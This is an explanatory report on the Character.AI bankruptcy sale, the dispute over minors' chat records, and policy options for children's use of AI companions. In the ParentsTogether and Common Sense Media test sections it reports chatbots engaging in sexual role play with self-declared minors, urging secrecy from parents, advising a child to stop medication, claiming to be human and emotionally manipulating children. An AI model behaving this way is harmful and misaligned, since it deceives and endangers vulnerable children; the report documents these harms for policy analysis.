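*Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) reports the cash figure. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports both the cash and the total. Together the two buyers offered more than $52 million.

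Neither sale is final. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete both sales around 31 December if the judge approves them.

### The dispute over children's chats

Forty state attorneys general filed a notice on 14 October asking for protections for children and consumers in any sale of Character.AI, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). A draft contract for bidders left out all nine conditions they set, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

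By late November the group had grown to 42, from 41 states and the District of Columbia. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) sets out their case. The records included conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, some with characters posing as therapists or doctors. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and it could pass the records on.

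The attorneys general argued that a bankrupt company must still follow privacy law. Federal law requires a company to get a parent's verified permission before sharing personal information about a child under 13, and Character.AI had told users in its policy that it did not sell their personal information for money. The attorneys general asked the court to reject Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder, but the court did not. They also asked it to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

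The company has since met part of that last demand. When it announced the auction result, it said that no under-18 users' accounts or associated data would go to Smirks and Pangs. Other users' information would move with the platform so they could keep their characters and chat histories. The company denied that the deal was a sale of user data to a data buyer. If it removes all accounts registered to minors, about 19 million US accounts will remain.

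This is a substantial concession, but it does not cover every child's chats. A minor who signed up with an adult birth date has what looks like an adult's account, so the age checks that determine who can chat may also determine whose records the company sells. Someone who began using the app at 15 and is now 18 may have years of childhood conversations in an adult account. The attorneys general had asked the court to protect chats that users wrote as minors, a wider category than the accounts of current minors. The company also did not say in its announcement what it would do with the records it held back.

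Kentucky's attorney general has alleged that Character.AI used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model, and the company says in its documentation that it trains on users' interactions. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that deleting a child's chats would not remove what a model had learned from them, and that the court should delay the sale until it knows how the company built its models. There are precedents for ordering companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2022 the FTC obtained an order requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any models built with data it had collected from children under 13 through its Kurbo programme.

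Applying that remedy here could destroy much of what Smirks and Pangs is paying for and leave less money for the company's creditors. A less drastic option is for the court to take advice from Lucy Thomson. The US Trustee, the official who oversees bankruptcy cases, appointed her as consumer privacy ombudsman on 18 November. According to the attorneys general, the company told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Jones wants the court to have those records reviewed before the sale because they could show whether minors' chats were used to train the models.

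## Age bans, safety duties or parental controls

Character.AI voluntarily ended chat for users under 18, and Congress and the states are still deciding what to require of other companies. Common Sense Media wants to keep companion chatbots away from everyone under 18. The council wanted companies to build in safeguards and be held accountable for harm, which would let children keep using the products. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, prefers parental controls with a few narrow rules and opposes bans and mandatory age checks.

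### The case for each approach

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), published on 10 April with advice from two doctors at a Stanford mental health laboratory, rates Character.AI "Unacceptable". It argues for an age limit of 18 because its testers received offensive replies, and also because Character.AI designs its companions to form emotional bonds and earns money when users return. Adolescents are also more impulsive than adults, and may use a companion to avoid the difficulties of real relationships. Common Sense Media accepts that the app can encourage creative writing, or let teenagers raise subjects they aren't ready to discuss with people they know. It argues that nobody can separate these benefits from the risks, because the companions will talk about almost anything and play almost any role, including a romantic partner.

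The council's approach assumes that companies can make chatbots safe enough for children if the law gives them a reason to. Companies know their products best and would pay for the protection, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as safe enough.

ITIF puts more weight on the differences between families. In *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (November 2025), it concedes that poorly designed companions can encourage one-sided attachments, but objects that a ban would remove the well-designed ones too. Ambrose (2026) sets out ITIF's alternative in more detail in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published in August. Ambrose recommends better parental controls, a setting that marks a device as a child's, and more research. Ambrose also wants policymakers to address conversations in which children express suicidal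 thoughts, so ITIF accepts that some protections should not depend on a parent's choices.

### The ParentsTogether test

*Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, published by the parents' advocacy group ParentsTogether Action in September 2025, describes a test of Character.AI accounts registered to minors. The group ran the test with the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for child safety online, before Character.AI ended chat for users under 18.

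Adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened an account for each. The 12-year-old's account gave her age as 13, the minimum. They picked ten chatbots likely to appeal to each child, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each of the 50 bots for 15 minutes and stated the child's age within the first five minutes. They then dropped the bots that gave only perfunctory replies and held longer conversations with the remaining 26. The researchers raised sensitive topics in some of these conversations, and the bots raised them in others.

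The researchers counted every reply with harmful content as one harmful interaction. In about 50 hours they logged 669:

| Category | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, self-harm and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

Fifty hours is 3,000 minutes, so the rate was one harmful reply every 4.5 minutes, which the groups rounded to five.

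That rate does not measure how often ordinary children meet such replies. The researchers gave some of the invented children particular vulnerabilities (one was lonely and had depression) and chose bots to suit them. The first round of conversations took 12.5 hours, so about three quarters of the total time must have gone to the 26 bots the researchers kept because they were more forthcoming. Because the researchers counted individual replies, one long sexual scene could also add many to the total. An estimate for ordinary children would need a random sample of minors' actual conversations.

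The test does show what a child could encounter. The accounts were registered to minors, the users said how young they were, and the bots were popular. Adult characters still took part in sexual role play, and several told the user to hide the relationship from their parents. One bot told a user to stop taking prescribed mental health medication. The groups published the transcripts, so readers can check their judgement of what was harmful.

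Common Sense Media's earlier tests support the finding. Testers using accounts modelled on teenagers got many refusals, but some found that the protections seemed to disappear in voice mode. In one voice conversation, a companion engaged in sexual behaviour with a user who had said they were 14.

### Content or attachment

Safeguards work best if the harm comes from particular replies, because a company can train its model not to write them and then test whether the training worked. About three quarters of the replies that ParentsTogether Action logged were harmful in themselves because they were sexual, violent or racist, or gave dangerous advice.

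The other 173 were attempts to deepen the child's attachment, in which bots claimed to be human, said they had felt abandoned while the child was away, or demanded more time. A company could train a model not to do much of this too. It would be harder to stop a child becoming attached to a patient, friendly chatbot that never writes anything objectionable, because a filter would have nothing to catch. If that kind of attachment is harmful in itself, better safeguards will not be enough, and the case for an age limit is much stronger.

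In November, the UK communications regulator Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions. The paper considers risks beyond individual harmful messages, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by the online safety organisation Children of the Digital Age. The article gives the example of a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle arguments with friends. Each answer may be acceptable, but the child could come to rely on the chatbot instead of talking to the friends.

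Surveys show that many young users see human qualities in these products. McStay and Bakir surveyed 1,009 British users of AI companions aged 13 to 18 for *Do AI Companions Understand?* (2026), and most thought the companions understood them. In the *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), by the British charity Internet Matters, 35% of children who used chatbots said it felt like talking to a friend.

Estimates of companion use depend heavily on the question asked. A Common Sense Media survey in 2025 found that 72% of American teenagers had ever used an AI companion and 52% used one several times a month. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) announced a survey of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17. Children of the Digital Age reports that 81% of those who used the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months, though Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots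 in UK* gives that figure for ages 11 to 17. Among chatbot users, 53% used them for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. A teenager who once tried a role play out of curiosity would count towards the American 72% but probably not towards the British 9%.

None of these surveys can test cause and effect. Lonely children may turn to chatbots, or chatbots may make children lonelier, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run an experiment or compare similar teenagers who did and did not lose access to chatbots. Internet Matters wrote in 2025 that the long-term effects of chatbots on children's development and wellbeing were unknown.

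Part of the disagreement is about what to do until there is better evidence. Common Sense Media wants to keep children off companion apps, partly because nobody has had time to understand the long-term risks. Ambrose wants safeguards aimed at documented harms, and warns policymakers against what ITIF calls the "addiction" narrative. Waiting for better evidence is reasonable if the likely harm is mild and reversible, but it is much harder to defend for conversations about suicide, which may be why ITIF makes an exception for them.

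### Age checks

Before its ban, Character.AI relied on users to give their real age. Common Sense Media calls this "woefully inadequate" and thinks it is increasingly possible to check ages while protecting privacy. ITIF replies that a ban on minors forces a company to check every user's age, and that some methods require adults to reveal their identity.

The accuracy of age checks matters as much as their privacy. The five chatbots in the study described earlier often misjudged the ages of children who did not state them, and even a fairly accurate system makes many mistakes on a large platform. Suppose a service has 18.9 million adult users and 2.1 million minors, roughly the mix of Character.AI's registered US accounts, and its system misjudges 5% of each group, a rate chosen only for illustration. It would wrongly treat 945,000 adults as minors and 105,000 minors as adults.

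Under safety duties, a company must also recognise children if it wants to give them a more restricted chatbot, but mistakes are less serious. An adult mistaken for a child gets the restricted chatbot, whereas under a ban the same adult loses access until they prove their age.

Ambrose's "child flag" avoids checking everyone's age. A parent would mark a device as a child's when setting it up, and apps and websites would read that signal without collecting identity documents. This is a good solution for families who use it, but the flag is optional, and a child could still use an unmarked device. Ambrose would also require services with age-restricted content to block flagged users. If legislators put companion chat in that category, the flag would work as a ban that parents could switch on.

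Britain's Online Safety Act already requires sites that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age assurance. Ofcom has opened an investigation into whether Novi, a companion chatbot company with between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly UK users, complied, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*. The requirement would not apply to a companion that kept children absorbed for hours but produced no pornography.

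### What teenagers would lose

ITIF says a ban would take away, among other things, support at any hour, patient tutoring, social skills practice, help with processing emotions, and a place to explore parts of one's personality. Availability does seem to matter. When Samaritans, a suicide prevention charity, asked a panel with relevant experience why people use chatbots for mental health support, its members pointed out that chatbots are always there, according to the charity's *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing*. In the Internet Matters research, 12% of child chatbot users said they had no one else to speak to. These children would probably lose most from a ban, but they may also be the most likely to become dependent on chatbots.

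Common Sense Media thinks the evidence that companions relieve loneliness is weak. It also suggests that a teenager who wants a non-judgemental listener may be safer with an ordinary AI assistant. If so, teenagers would lose less from a ban limited to companions than ITIF fears. Tutoring, for instance, does not need a chatbot that simulates a relationship.

This depends on telling companions and assistants apart, which is difficult in law and in practice. ITIF says that the CHAT Act, a 2025 Senate bill requiring parents to register a child's companion account, would also have covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Siri. Under a definition that broad, restrictions meant for artificial friends would also apply to homework help, a much more common use in Ofcom's survey. A narrow definition would miss the same intimate conversations when children have them with a general assistant. Australia's online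 safety regulator, eSafety, asked about this in an early 2026 survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 for *Talking to machines* (2026).

Companies also have a commercial interest in the definition. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. Ambrose also recommends definitions with exemptions. ITIF's concern about overly broad laws is fair, but an exemption for general assistants would exclude the chatbots that most children use from the rules.

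### What parents can see

Character.AI introduced a weekly report for parents in March 2025. It listed how long a teenager spent on the platform, which characters they used most and how long they spent with each, but not what they talked about. The teenager had to add the parent's email address, and ParentsTogether Action found that this option was not part of the normal sign-up.

Parents also can't supervise their children's use of a product they don't know exists, and Common Sense Media says many parents don't know about it. In the Colorado suit, the parents said they had blocked and vetted apps and still missed Character.AI. Ambrose argues for controls that are easier to find and understand, such as time limits, privacy settings and content filters. These would help attentive parents, but a time limit does not reveal a conversation about suicide, and a filter may miss it.

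Letting parents read the chats would solve that problem, but few teenagers will speak freely to a companion if a parent is reading. ITIF values companions partly because teenagers can tell them things they would not say in real life. A sensible compromise is to alert parents only to signs of serious danger. The company would then have to detect those signs reliably, so this form of parental control depends on a safety duty. Such alerts would also do little about an attachment that develops slowly without a crisis.

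Compulsory parental controls also have critics. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits, change privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. Ambrose calls the bill flawed but praises its emphasis on parents. Mullin (2026) objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that the bill would take a choice away from families.

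### Which approach the law follows

California has come closest to the council's approach with SB 243, which became law in October 2025 and which ITIF describes as the first law of its kind. It does not ban minors, but it requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. ITIF presents Character.AI's ban on under-18 chat as a response to this law, though the company cited news reports and regulators' questions.

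The main federal proposal for a ban is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025 with three other senators. It would bar companies from offering minors AI companions that simulate personal relationships. According to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's office, the bill would also require all chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that the bill would require every chatbot to verify users' ages, so it would also affect adults who never use an AI companion.

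The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0 on 30 April 2026. More than 400 parents had written in support, and Megan Garcia attended the vote, according to Tech Oversight (2026), a group that backs the bill. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy advocates consider the bill's language too broad. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it. Like KOSA, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

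Other senators have proposed rules that would leave minors some access:

| Measure | Approach to minors | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Access with safeguards | Law since October 2025 |
| GUARD Act | No companion chatbots | Approved by Senate committee, April 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Parental consent and controls | Approved by Senate committee, August 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Safety and privacy rules, with a role for parents | Introduced June 2026 |
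| Kim–Husted bill | Parental safeguards; no romantic interactions or encouragement of self-harm | Introduced July 2026 |
| SB 760 (Michigan) | Age assurance and limits on content and design | Passed one chamber |

Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes the Kim–Husted bill.

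The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) had counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states by 19 November. Michigan's bill would combine age assurance with a ban on some content for minors and restrictions on chatbots that imitate emotion, but it would not ban minors or require a parent's consent. Both the state's attorney general and private individuals could enforce it.

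Ambrose warns that differing state laws will complicate compliance without protecting children well. Companies may find it simplest to apply the strictest state's rules everywhere. A few states could then in effect set the national age limit, even if Congress passes nothing.
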